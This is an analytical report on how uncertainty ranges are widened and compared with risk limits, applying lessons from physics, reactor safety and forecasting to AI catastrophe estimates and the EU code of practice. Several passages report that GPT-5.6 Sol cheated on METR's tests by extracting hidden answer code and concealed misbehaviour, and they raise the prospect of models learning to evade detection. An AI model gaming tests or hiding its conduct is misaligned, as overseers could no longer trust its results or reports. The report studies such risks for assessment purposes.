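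Measurements of the speed of light offer a small test of the rule outside Shlyakhter's main sample. Of the nine published values discussed earlier, three were more than 1.96 standard errors from the modern value, which therefore fell outside their 95% ranges. If the ranges had been widened by the factor of 1.9 for physical measurements, only Birge's 1942 recommended value would still have missed, because it was off by 4.1 times its stated standard error. Eight out of nine is close to what the rule should produce, although several of the measurements shared the same error and so are not independent tests.

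The rule also works for France's population, but any factor above about 3 would have worked too, so this case doesn't show that 4.1 was right.

### When the range is already wide, or in the wrong place

Shlyakhter and Kammen had to assume how confident the original forecasters were, and their assumptions were inconsistent. They treated the old population ranges as 68% ranges when they estimated u, but treated the current ones as 95% ranges when they applied it, to allow for "(hopefully) improved reliability". If they had treated the French range as a 68% range too, the widened 95% range would have been 51.5 to 65.3 million, twice as wide as theirs.

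An assessor may have already widened a range, as the IPCC in effect did with its 2013 sea-level projections by calling them only "likely". Multiplying that range by a factor from older, uncorrected forecasts would count the same uncertainty twice.

Cautious inputs can have the same effect. Shlyakhter worked through an estimate of children's cancer risk from benzene in soil. He set the amount of benzene, the soil swallowed and benzene's potency at their 95th percentiles, and body weight at its 5th. This gave a lifetime risk of about 9 in a billion, about six times the 95th percentile when the inputs vary independently. By coincidence, it is also close to the 95th percentile that his rule gives with u = 1. An analyst who used cautious inputs and then applied the rule would therefore have corrected twice.

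His derivation also assumes that the central estimate is unbiased. If there is evidence of bias, as with the IPCC's 2007 range, which left out ice flow, it is better to move the range first and then decide how much to widen it.

The effect of widening a lognormal range also depends on whether the analyst holds the median or the mean fixed. For an error factor of 5, treating the 5th and 95th percentiles as the 20th and 80th makes the mean nearly four times as high if the median stays fixed. If the analyst holds the mean fixed instead, widening the range doesn't change whether the mean exceeds a risk limit.

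### Ranges too wide to use

The Reactor Safety Study's 90% range for a core melt was 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year. If reactor analysts were as overconfident as the population forecasters, Shlyakhter's formula with u = 3 would widen that range to about 1 in 9 million to 1 in 46. The wider range contains nearly every figure that anyone in the dispute proposed. But the formula also gives a chance of about 1 percent that the yearly probability is greater than 1, which is impossible. If the analyst keeps the impossible values, the mean is infinite, so any finite mean depends entirely on where the analyst cuts the distribution off.

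Reading the 5th percentile as the 20th causes a milder version of this problem. For a component with a median failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 10, the new range is 1 in 9 million to 1 in 1,100. About 86 percent of the new mean comes from the 5 percent of the distribution above that range, where the analyst has the least evidence.

A widening rule can also leave out what scientists know about the hazard. Shlyakhter and Kammen used u = 1 to widen a 1989 projection that sea level would rise 33 centimeters by 2050, give or take 32. The quick formula raises the chance of a rise of 150 centimeters or more from about 1 in 8,000, on a bell curve, to about 3 percent. Sea level has since risen only about 9 centimeters in 30 years, and ice sheets would have to shrink at an extraordinary rate for the rise to reach 150 centimeters by 2050.

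An operating record can narrow a range that has been widened. American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt when Rasmussen's team finished its work. If the true rate had been 1 in 46 per reactor-year, there would have been only about a 1 percent chance of such a record, so an analyst could have ruled out most of the top of the widened range. An analyst can't make this check for a hazard with no operating record, and the mean may then depend more on the choice of widening rule than on anything known about the hazard.

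## Do these lessons carry over to estimates of AI catastrophe?

A rule for widening uncertainty ranges needs a stated range and a record of similar past errors, and estimates of catastrophic risk from AI often lack one or both. Some researchers publish distributions for the harm AI could do, and others survey experts. The companies that build the most capable systems mostly describe the risk in words.

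### How assessors state AI risk

The nearest counterpart to the reactor study is a set of nine risk models for cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the nonprofit SaferAI, calculate the harm from each kind of attack as

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

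They split each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code, and multiply the chances of success at each step. They first estimate the harm without AI, mostly from past incidents. Then they estimate how that harm would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve test problems of a given difficulty. Each input is a probability distribution, so the result is also a distribution.

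Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For the other eight models, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. Both groups assessed the ransomware model, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

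In two scenarios, AI at its late-2025 level appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts thought that the tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent reduction came from the experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without AI and therefore had a lower mean.

Estimates for biological attacks depend even more on judgment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident data, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

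Survey questions address catastrophe more directly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters" with strong records on short-term questions. According to the Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. The two groups' estimates barely converged over months of structured debate.

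Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates its own systems in words. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it called the risk of the model taking actions that lead to catastrophe "very low but not negligible", excluding cases where deliberate human misuse is central. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Alignment risk is the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 largely by comparing it with Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had also rated very low.

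Readers can use these words to rank models, but not to compare the risk with a numerical limit. If the risk tripled with each of three successive models, it would end up 27 times as high, yet each card could still accurately describe it as very low but higher than before. Later events can't show that "very low" was wrong either, because an AI incident is evidence of a failed estimate only if someone published a probability for it beforehand.

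### Why the same errors are likely

AI assessors ask experts for ranges in much the same way as earlier researchers did. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. This procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence, but nobody can check whether it did without knowing the true values. The researchers tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average. The correlation between the two averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges when they disagreed with their colleagues. The analysis gave all nine experts equal weight, without the test questions that Cooke's method uses.

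There is also direct evidence that people's ranges for AI progress are too narrow. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. When they estimated what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest, their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer falls inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore tell that his readers were overconfident years before learning the outcome. However, they were volunteers, not a panel of specialists.

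Lists of AI scenarios are also incomplete. Murray and colleagues write that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different method from theirs. But they also left out most of the ways defenders might respond, which could make their estimates too high. As in the reactor study, the omissions don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

Shared causes of failure are a particular problem when one AI system helps with every step of an attack. If an attack has ten steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 11 percent of the time. If a better AI system raises each step to 90 percent, the whole attack succeeds 35 percent of the time. An expert who underestimates the system will probably set all ten probabilities too low. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking all the values in each simulated attack from a single expert, which keeps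 a pessimist's answers together. That doesn't help if the whole panel makes the same mistake, which is especially likely for the five simulated experts because they are all the same language model.

Finally, many assessors have a stake in the answer. NASA's managers needed the shuttle to seem safe, and an AI company that rates its own model as too dangerous may have to delay selling it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic made one of its risk thresholds harder to cross by rewording it, while calling the change a clarification. Outside evaluators depend on the companies for access. When the nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, although METR (2026) says that none of its conclusions changed as a result. People who work on AI safety can have the opposite incentive, since high estimates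 attract attention to their field. These incentives are a good reason to check an estimate, but they don't show how large the error is.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Rasmussen's team could at least look up how often pumps and valves failed. AI assessors have little data of this kind, because attackers rarely publicize their failures and companies often keep quiet about attacks on them. No verifiable data connect an AI system's test scores with how much it helps an attacker. Shlyakhter calculated a widening factor for physical measurements by comparing past estimates with later, better values. Nobody can do the same for AI risk ranges without such values to compare.

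AI systems also change much faster than reactors. The NRC could return to Surry and Peach Bottom after fifteen years and study the same plants, with modifications. Murray and colleagues based their "current" AI on a system that solved 55 percent of the cybersecurity tasks in a benchmark called Cybench. By the end of the same year the best score was 82 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Anyone can put a newer score into the risk models, but the human experts were least certain about the harm at the highest scores.

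Unlike valves, criminals change their behavior in response to scrutiny. The ransomware group Clop was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files, but now increasingly just steals them. An attack rate from two years ago may reflect methods that attackers have since abandoned.

Near misses are also harder to interpret for AI than for a reactor, where fewer of them would normally lower the estimated risk. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tests, and OpenAI reported that the model had concealed misbehavior. METR took some reassurance from this, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behavior. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection.

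Experts also disagree so much that widening one person's range may not be enough to include other people's estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' medians for extinction differed by a factor of eight. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, however, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts and the uncertainty individual experts reported each accounted for about half of the variation in a large set of AI forecasts. If that refers to variance, combining all the experts' distributions would give a spread only about 1.4 times that of a typical expert.

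These differences are good reasons not to apply a widening factor from physics or reactor safety to AI risk estimates, but they aren't evidence that AI assessors' ranges are wide enough. Scarce data and rapid change only make it harder to judge how wide a range should be. The older cases are therefore a better guide to the kinds of errors in AI risk estimates than to their size.

### Forecasts of AI progress

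Forecasts of AI capabilities provide a better test because the outcomes are known within a few years. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would achieve on four benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first round of forecasts with the scores in June 2022.

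| Benchmark | Central forecast | Outcome | Place in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | far upper tail |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% | far upper tail |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher | upper tail, but plausible |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | somewhat lower | lower tail, but plausible |

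The forecasting platform, Hypermind, limited how wide some ranges could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that, without this limit, his 90% range for MMLU would have contained the outcome. He thought his range for MATH would very likely have missed the outcome anyway.

Like the comparisons of Arctic sea ice, the MATH result depended on the end date. On the day the forecasts closed, developers announced a new system that raised the record from about 7 to 50 percent. If the forecasts had closed a day earlier, the central forecast would have been too high.

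Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again in 2023, though the MATH result fell within their range. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that Steinhardt's own forecasts did better, with the outcomes at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus did about as well as his. Two questions are a small sample, but they show that forecasters could give reasonable ranges for AI progress.

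The tournament's forecasters also underestimated AI. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

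The four outcomes are not independent, because better language models improve all these scores together. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. At the other extreme, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3 percent for superforecasters and 8.6 percent for experts. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between these extremes, and it is stronger against the superforecasters.

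The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not skeptical of new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

### Forecasts with only a median to score

Many AI surveys publish a median without enough detail to check the ranges around it. Medians can reveal bias but not overconfidence. Epoch AI compared the median answers of 421 forecasters with what happened by the end of 2025.

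| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

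Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast. If the forecasts were unbiased and independent, at least five would be above it about 23 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of bias. Most of these forecasters already expected very rapid progress, which makes their underestimate of revenue more surprising.

A more mainstream panel did worse. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, however, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while the forecast for 2026 implied about two.

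The panel's next wrong forecast may be about METR's time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the horizon for 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

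Ajeya Cotra, who came third among Epoch's 421 forecasters, did state a range. In January 2026 she predicted that the time horizon for 50 percent success would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent range of about 15 to 40 hours. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she thought it would exceed 100 hours. It's too early to say whether her first range missed, because the year isn't over, and METR may not have long enough tasks to settle the question.

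Some forecasts have been too aggressive. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, projected extremely fast progress, and the group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026), found that actual progress had been slower. Metaculus's median dates for general AI have also moved later at times. Over several years, though, forecast dates have mostly moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group it reviewed had shortened its estimates. These revisions show only that people changed their minds. The new dates haven't been scored against outcomes and could also be wrong.

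### Three answers for one model

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a modeling choice can matter more than the stated range. The model sometimes exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon for 50 percent success in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
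| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first range excludes both of the other central estimates. It accounts for chance variation in the results, but not for the possibility that METR should have treated cheating differently. Widening it on a logarithmic scale by 1.9, the factor for physical measurements, would give about 2.4 to 125 hours, which includes the second estimate but not the third.

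The choice hardly mattered for earlier models, which cheated less, so METR could not have used a record of past errors to judge how much to widen the range. Unlike the reactor study, METR published all the alternatives, and it considered none of them a robust measurement.

### From capability to catastrophe

A large error about what an AI system can do doesn't necessarily mean a large error about the danger. METR's three estimates of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do differed by a factor of more than 20, but METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR based this conclusion on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

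Suppose an assessor calculates

chance of catastrophe = chance that a capability arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

and puts the first at 10 percent and the second at 5 percent, for a total of 0.5 percent. If the capability then arrives, the total rises to 5 percent. An error like the superforecasters', who gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, could therefore make a near-term risk estimate about ten times too low.

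Uncertainty about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive matters much less for risk estimates that run to 2100. AGI here means AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Raising that to 100 percent would increase the total risk by only a quarter if the probability of catastrophe once AGI exists stayed the same. That probability might change, because faster progress would leave less time to prepare, while early accidents could prompt stricter precautions. Superforecasters on the panel also give a median of 80 percent, which suggests that the eightfold disagreement about extinction in the earlier tournament was mostly about what would happen after AGI arrived.

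The forecasting record doesn't settle that disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The superforecasters' larger errors about AI progress give them reason to reconsider when dangerous capabilities might arrive, but not enough reason to adopt the experts' estimate of 3 percent.

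The closest thing to a scored risk estimate in these surveys is a forecast about OpenAI's own risk ratings. Epoch AI's forecasters gave a median probability of 30 percent that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Events with a 30 percent probability happen often, so this one outcome doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong. The rating also describes what a model could help someone do, not an attack that took place.

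As with reactors, years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the tournament's extinction estimates of 3 percent and 0.38 percent were spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, four years of survival would be only about 1.001 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

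## What corrections should an AI risk range get before it is compared with a limit?

An AI risk range may need eight corrections before anyone can fairly compare it with a risk limit. The table pairs each correction with an earlier failure that shows why it matters.

| Step | Correction | A failure that motivates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State what the range covers | Newspapers treated the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range as complete, although it left out faster ice flow |
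| 2 | Add omitted scenarios | Japan's hazard model contained no earthquake as large as Tohoku |
| 3 | Publish disagreement between assessors | NASA's managers used 1 in 100,000 when engineers thought the risk was 1 in 100 |
| 4 | Obtain independent review | The NRC conceded that the reactor study's peer review had been inadequate |
| 5 | Score assessors on questions with known answers | British experts' 75% ranges for COVID-19 deaths contained the outcome 36 percent of the time |
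| 6 | Widen the range by a stated rule | The median Forecast Hub model's 95% ranges missed 21 percent of outcomes |
| 7 | Add a model-failure term | IHME's first COVID-19 model could not produce a second wave |
| 8 | Name the statistic that the limit applies to | EPRI's abstract applied a factor to the reactor study's mean that its analysts had applied to the median |

The first five steps can shift the range as well as change its width, so they come before the widening. The statistic comes last because analysts need it only for the final comparison, but whoever sets the limit should choose it before seeing the range. Otherwise they could pick the statistic that gives the result they prefer.

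### A range that ends at the limit

Suppose analysts at an AI company estimate the yearly chance that someone uses the company's model to kill at least 1,000 people. They state a 90% range of 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. These figures are invented.

This is the lognormal range from the start of the report, with a median of 1 in 100,000 and a mean of about 2.7 in 100,000. The true risk has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit, but the mean is only about a quarter of the limit, so the model appears to pass.

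### What the range covers and what it omits

The analysts should first write down which events, users and safeguards they considered. Suppose they looked only at attacks made through the company's own service with its safeguards working, and left out the possibility that someone steals the model and runs it without safeguards. Writing this down doesn't change any numbers, but it shows that the range can't be compared with a limit on all catastrophic misuse.

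When reactor regulators set a risk limit, they also specify what the estimates compared with it should cover. In a staff paper, the NRC (1997) said its proposed guideline for core damage was meant for estimates that cover all the events that can start an accident, inside or outside the plant, whether the reactor is running or shut down.

AI companies tend to judge each risk separately. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies' safety frameworks often don't explain how to combine several risks into an overall judgment. If the company in the example had five separate risks with a mean of 2.7 in 100,000 each, every one would be well below the limit, but together they would come to about 1.3 in 10,000, which is above it.

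The next step is to estimate the risk from the scenarios left out. When the probabilities are small, the analysts can add the means. If theft of the model adds a mean risk of 1 in 100,000, the total rises from 2.7 to 3.7 in 100,000. Together, the omitted scenarios would have to add about 7.3 in 100,000, nearly three times the risk already counted, to bring the mean up to the limit. The analysts can't add the ends of the ranges this way, because separate risks are unlikely to all be at their 95th percentiles at once.

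Analysts also need a way to find what they missed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from categories such as what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, rather than from a list of familiar attacks. Analysts trace how each category could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to the system features that would enable them.

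General-purpose AI has many more possible uses than a reactor, so its list of scenarios is likely to have more gaps. The difference is smaller than Jackson and colleagues suggest. They think analysts in nuclear power and aerospace can clearly specify and bound the ways a system fails, but reactor analysts struggled to model operators who take a wrong action. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people can't conceive of all the relevant events. Analysts can't add a scenario nobody has thought of, so they have to allow for it in the model-failure term. Once they estimate a scenario separately, they should take it out of that term to avoid counting it twice.

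The rest of the example assumes that the omitted scenarios turned out to be negligible, so the range is still 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000.

### When a second assessor disagrees

Suppose a second team assesses the same model and gives a range ten times higher, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A gap this large is plausible, since the human experts in the ransomware study sometimes gave estimates more than ten times higher than the simulated experts did.

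| How the two ranges are combined | Mean | Verdict on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average the ends on a logarithmic scale | 8.4 in 100,000 | below the limit |
| Average the two probability distributions | 1.5 in 10,000 | above the limit |

Averaging the endpoints of the two ranges hides the disagreement between them, as it did with the three experts' ranges discussed earlier. If the company averages the distributions instead, the disagreement is preserved and the chance that the risk is above the limit is 28 percent. A reader who sees only the combined range can't tell that the result of the comparison with the limit depended on the averaging method. The company should therefore publish both original ranges and explain how it combined them.

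Jackson and colleagues found that most work on catastrophic AI risk leaves disagreement implicit. Researchers discuss it in words or describe several scenarios without giving probabilities. Readers then know that experts disagree, but not whether they disagree enough to affect a comparison with a limit.

### Review and test questions

An independent reviewer can find errors that widening the range wouldn't correct. If the company's median is too low by a factor of four, the correct mean is about 1.1 in 10,000, which is above the limit even if the stated width is right. The reviewer may instead find that the median is too high because the analysts chose cautious inputs. Like the Lewis panel, a reviewer may be certain that a range is too narrow but unable to say how wide it should be, so the later steps are still needed.

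The company should also test its assessors, for example by asking them for 90% ranges on 20 questions about cyberattacks or AI progress whose answers will be known within a few months. If only 12 of the 20 ranges (60%) contain the answer, that suggests treating the assessors' 90% range for catastrophic risk as a 60% range.

But twenty questions are too few to measure coverage precisely. If the misses are independent, a standard 90 percent confidence interval for the assessors' true coverage runs from about 39 to 78 percent. The questions are also easier to learn from than a catastrophe that has never happened. So good coverage on the test would be only modest reassurance, but poor coverage would be a good reason to widen the range.

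### Widening without AI data

If the analysts keep the median at 1 in 100,000 and treat the ends of their range as the 20th and 80th percentiles, the chance that the risk is above the limit rises from 5 to 20 percent. The mean rises from 2.7 in 100,000 to about 40 in 100,000, which is four times the limit. This calculation excludes values above 1, which are impossible for a probability.

More than half of the widened mean comes from yearly risks above 1 in 100, although the widened range gives them a total probability of only 0.6 percent. Even if the analysts could rule out those values, the mean would still be about 1.8 in 10,000, so the verdict in this case doesn't depend on them.

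Whether the model passes depends on how much the analysts widen the range. Under the milder rule for reactor components, which treats the ends as the 12th and 88th percentiles, the mean would be about 6.8 in 100,000 and the model would still pass. Either rule is defensible, so the company should commit to one before it calculates the result.

Nobody has the data to choose a widening factor for AI risk, but analysts can partly get around this by calculating how large the factor would have to be to change the verdict. In this example, the mean reaches the limit if the range becomes about 1.5 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 1.5 is the right correction if the assessors' 90% ranges contain the true value only about 72% of the time.

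| Source of the factor | Times as wide |
|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | about 1 |
| **Needed to bring the example's mean to the limit** | **1.5** |
| Median Forecast Hub model, assuming bell-curve errors | 1.6 |
| Medical research | 1.8 |
| Physical measurements | 1.9 |
| Population and energy forecasts | 4.1 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 4.6 |

All but one of these factors would put the mean above the limit, so the model passes only if its assessors are better calibrated than most of the groups in the table. The 20 test questions don't establish whether they are, since the results are consistent with 72 percent coverage. The factors don't show that the risk is too high, because they come from measurable quantities, mostly on ordinary scales, and may not apply to the logarithm of a probability.

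Widening the range also doesn't correct a wrong median, and it can make a model fail when it should pass. Suppose the company's median is 1 in 100,000 but should be 1 in a million. If the analysts widen the range without correcting the median, the mean is about 4 in 10,000 and the model fails. If they correct the median first and then widen the range by the same factor, the mean is about 4 in 100,000 and the model passes.

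The analysts can also count the same uncertainty twice if they combine several assessors' distributions before widening. The combined range already includes the disagreement between assessors, so a widening factor based on individual ranges would be too large. If the analysts have a track record for combined ranges, they should base the factor on that. To avoid the same double counting, they should replace deliberately cautious inputs with best estimates before widening the range.

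Finally, assessors who know the rule can shrink their ranges in advance. An assessor who believes the range should be 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 can report 1 in 325,000 to 1 in 31,000. Treating that as a 60% range and widening it restores the original, so the rule no longer corrects any overconfidence. Basing each assessor's factor on their scored answers would discourage this, because assessors whose ranges were too narrow on the test questions would have their other ranges widened more. But an assessor could answer the test honestly and shrink only the range for catastrophe, which nobody can score. The company can make this harder by collecting the ranges before it announces the factor and keeping the original answers for reviewers to inspect.

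### A 1 percent chance that the analysis is wrong

Now return to the original range, without the widening. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis rests on a serious flaw, and that if it does, the yearly risk is 1 in 100. The mean becomes

0.99 × 2.7 in 100,000 + 0.01 × 1 in 100 ≈ 1.3 in 10,000

which is above the limit. About four fifths of this mean comes from the possible flaw, although the analysts think a flaw is unlikely.

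A 1 percent chance that the analysis is flawed is not especially pessimistic, since 1 to 6 percent of scientific measurements seem to be badly wrong. The risk under a flawed analysis, 1 in 100, is a guess, and the comparison with the limit depends on it. At 1 in 100, a chance of a flaw of about 0.7 percent is enough to bring the mean up to the limit, but at 1 in 1,000 the chance would have to be about 7.5 percent. The analysts should publish both inputs so that readers can try other values.

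If the analysts add the model-failure term as well as widening the range, the mean rises to about 4.9 in 10,000, but they count some of the uncertainty twice. The original range gives only about a 1 in 2.5 million chance that the yearly risk is above 1 in 100, so the term adds a possibility that the range almost excludes. The widened range already puts that chance at 0.6 percent. Using both corrections makes sense only if the widening factor comes from data that exclude the worst errors, as Shlyakhter's did, because the model-failure term can then cover those errors.

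### Median, mean or 95th percentile

The same corrections have very different effects on the three statistics that a limit could apply to.

| Version of the range | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance that the risk is above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| Read as a 60% range | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,100 | 20% |
| As stated, with a 1% chance of a flaw | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 8,700 | 6% |

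If the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to the median, the model passes in every row. If it applies to the mean, the model passes only with the stated range. If it applies to the 95th percentile, the model is exactly at the limit with the stated range and fails after either correction.

Neither correction changes the median much, so a limit on the median gives a company no reason to admit uncertainty. Widening the range raises the 95th percentile, but that percentile barely reflects a small chance that the analysis is flawed and the risk is much higher. If the risk under a flawed analysis were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the 95th percentile would stay the same, while the mean would rise to about 1 in 1,000.

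The mean is easier to interpret than the other two because it is the overall chance of a catastrophe in a year, given everything the assessors are unsure about. If 100 models each operated for 100 years with a mean risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the assessors' probabilities were sound, the expected number of catastrophes would be one. But the mean depends on extreme values, where the evidence is weakest.

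American reactor regulators start by comparing the mean with their guideline. According to NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, they use the mean because of how the commission developed its guidelines. Applying the same numerical limits to 95th percentiles would therefore set a stricter standard than the NRC intended.

The mean in the NRC's guide includes uncertainty about the inputs, but includes uncertainty about the model only where the analyst has explicitly represented it. A plant's owner must therefore also show that reasonable alternative assumptions wouldn't significantly change the result. The owner can address risks outside the analysis by extending it, accepting a stricter guideline, or arguing that the missing risks don't matter to the decision. The closer the result is to a guideline, the more detail the NRC expects.

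This second check would be hard to apply to AI. The NRC counts an alternative assumption as reasonable only if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as the original's. Specialists in AI risk agree on few assumptions, so a company could dismiss nearly every alternative as unproven. A model-failure term doesn't require specialists to accept a specific alternative, so it may be more useful for AI than for reactors.

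### What the EU code requires

In 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. That part includes some version of most of the eight corrections, but usually without a method for making them.

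| Correction | What companies agree to do | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State what the range covers | Explain their assumptions about how people will use the model, and when their case for releasing it would no longer hold | Whether to give a range at all |
| Add omitted scenarios | Search for risks in a structured way and develop scenarios for each | How to allow for risks that nobody identified |
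| Publish disagreement | Give regulators any available reports from outside evaluators | Whether to report disagreement among their own assessors |
| Obtain independent review | Use independent evaluators or justify an exception | How reviewers should check a probability |
| Score assessors | Consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" | How to measure accuracy |
| Widen the range | Include a safety margin for uncertainty | How large the margin should be |
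| Add a model-failure term | Let the margin reflect the assessment's limitations | What probability to give a flawed assessment |
| Name the statistic | Define measurable levels of risk, based on what the model can do | Whether to compare a median, mean or percentile |

Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may do so in words. The code gives "moderate" as an example of an acceptable estimate, which has the same drawback as Anthropic's "very low". The risk levels can also be defined by capabilities alone, so a company can follow the code without comparing a probability with a limit.

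The code comes closest to a rule for widening ranges where it refers to historical accuracy. AI companies have no record of past catastrophe estimates to check for accuracy, but another part of the code could produce a record of forecasts. For each risk with defined levels, a company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest level its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

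Regulators could score those forecasts. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the code would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. The code names four risks that every company must assess: weapons such as biological and chemical ones, loss of control, cyberattacks, and manipulation. If ten companies each gave a 90% range for each risk, regulators would have 40 ranges to score. Many of these could miss at once because of a single unexpected advance in AI, and the scores would test forecasts of capabilities, not harm. They would still be better evidence for a widening factor than measurements of the speed of light.

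The code is stronger on independent review. An evaluator counts as independent only if it doesn't depend on the company for money, operations or management, and the company doesn't control its conclusions. After release, companies must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These rules deal with some of the pressures on outside evaluators, although companies still set the criteria for selecting them.

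### Company practice and published proposals

Companies' own frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk. OpenAI, for instance, sorts capabilities into levels such as High and Critical and requires certain safeguards at each level. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often omit the safety margins the EU code calls for. They also found little specific guidance on how to present a risk estimate so that it is useful for a decision and still shows the uncertainty.

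Replacing words with a single score can hide uncertainty and make an estimate look more precise than it is. Publishing a range, along with its scope and the assessors' disagreement, would partly avoid this.

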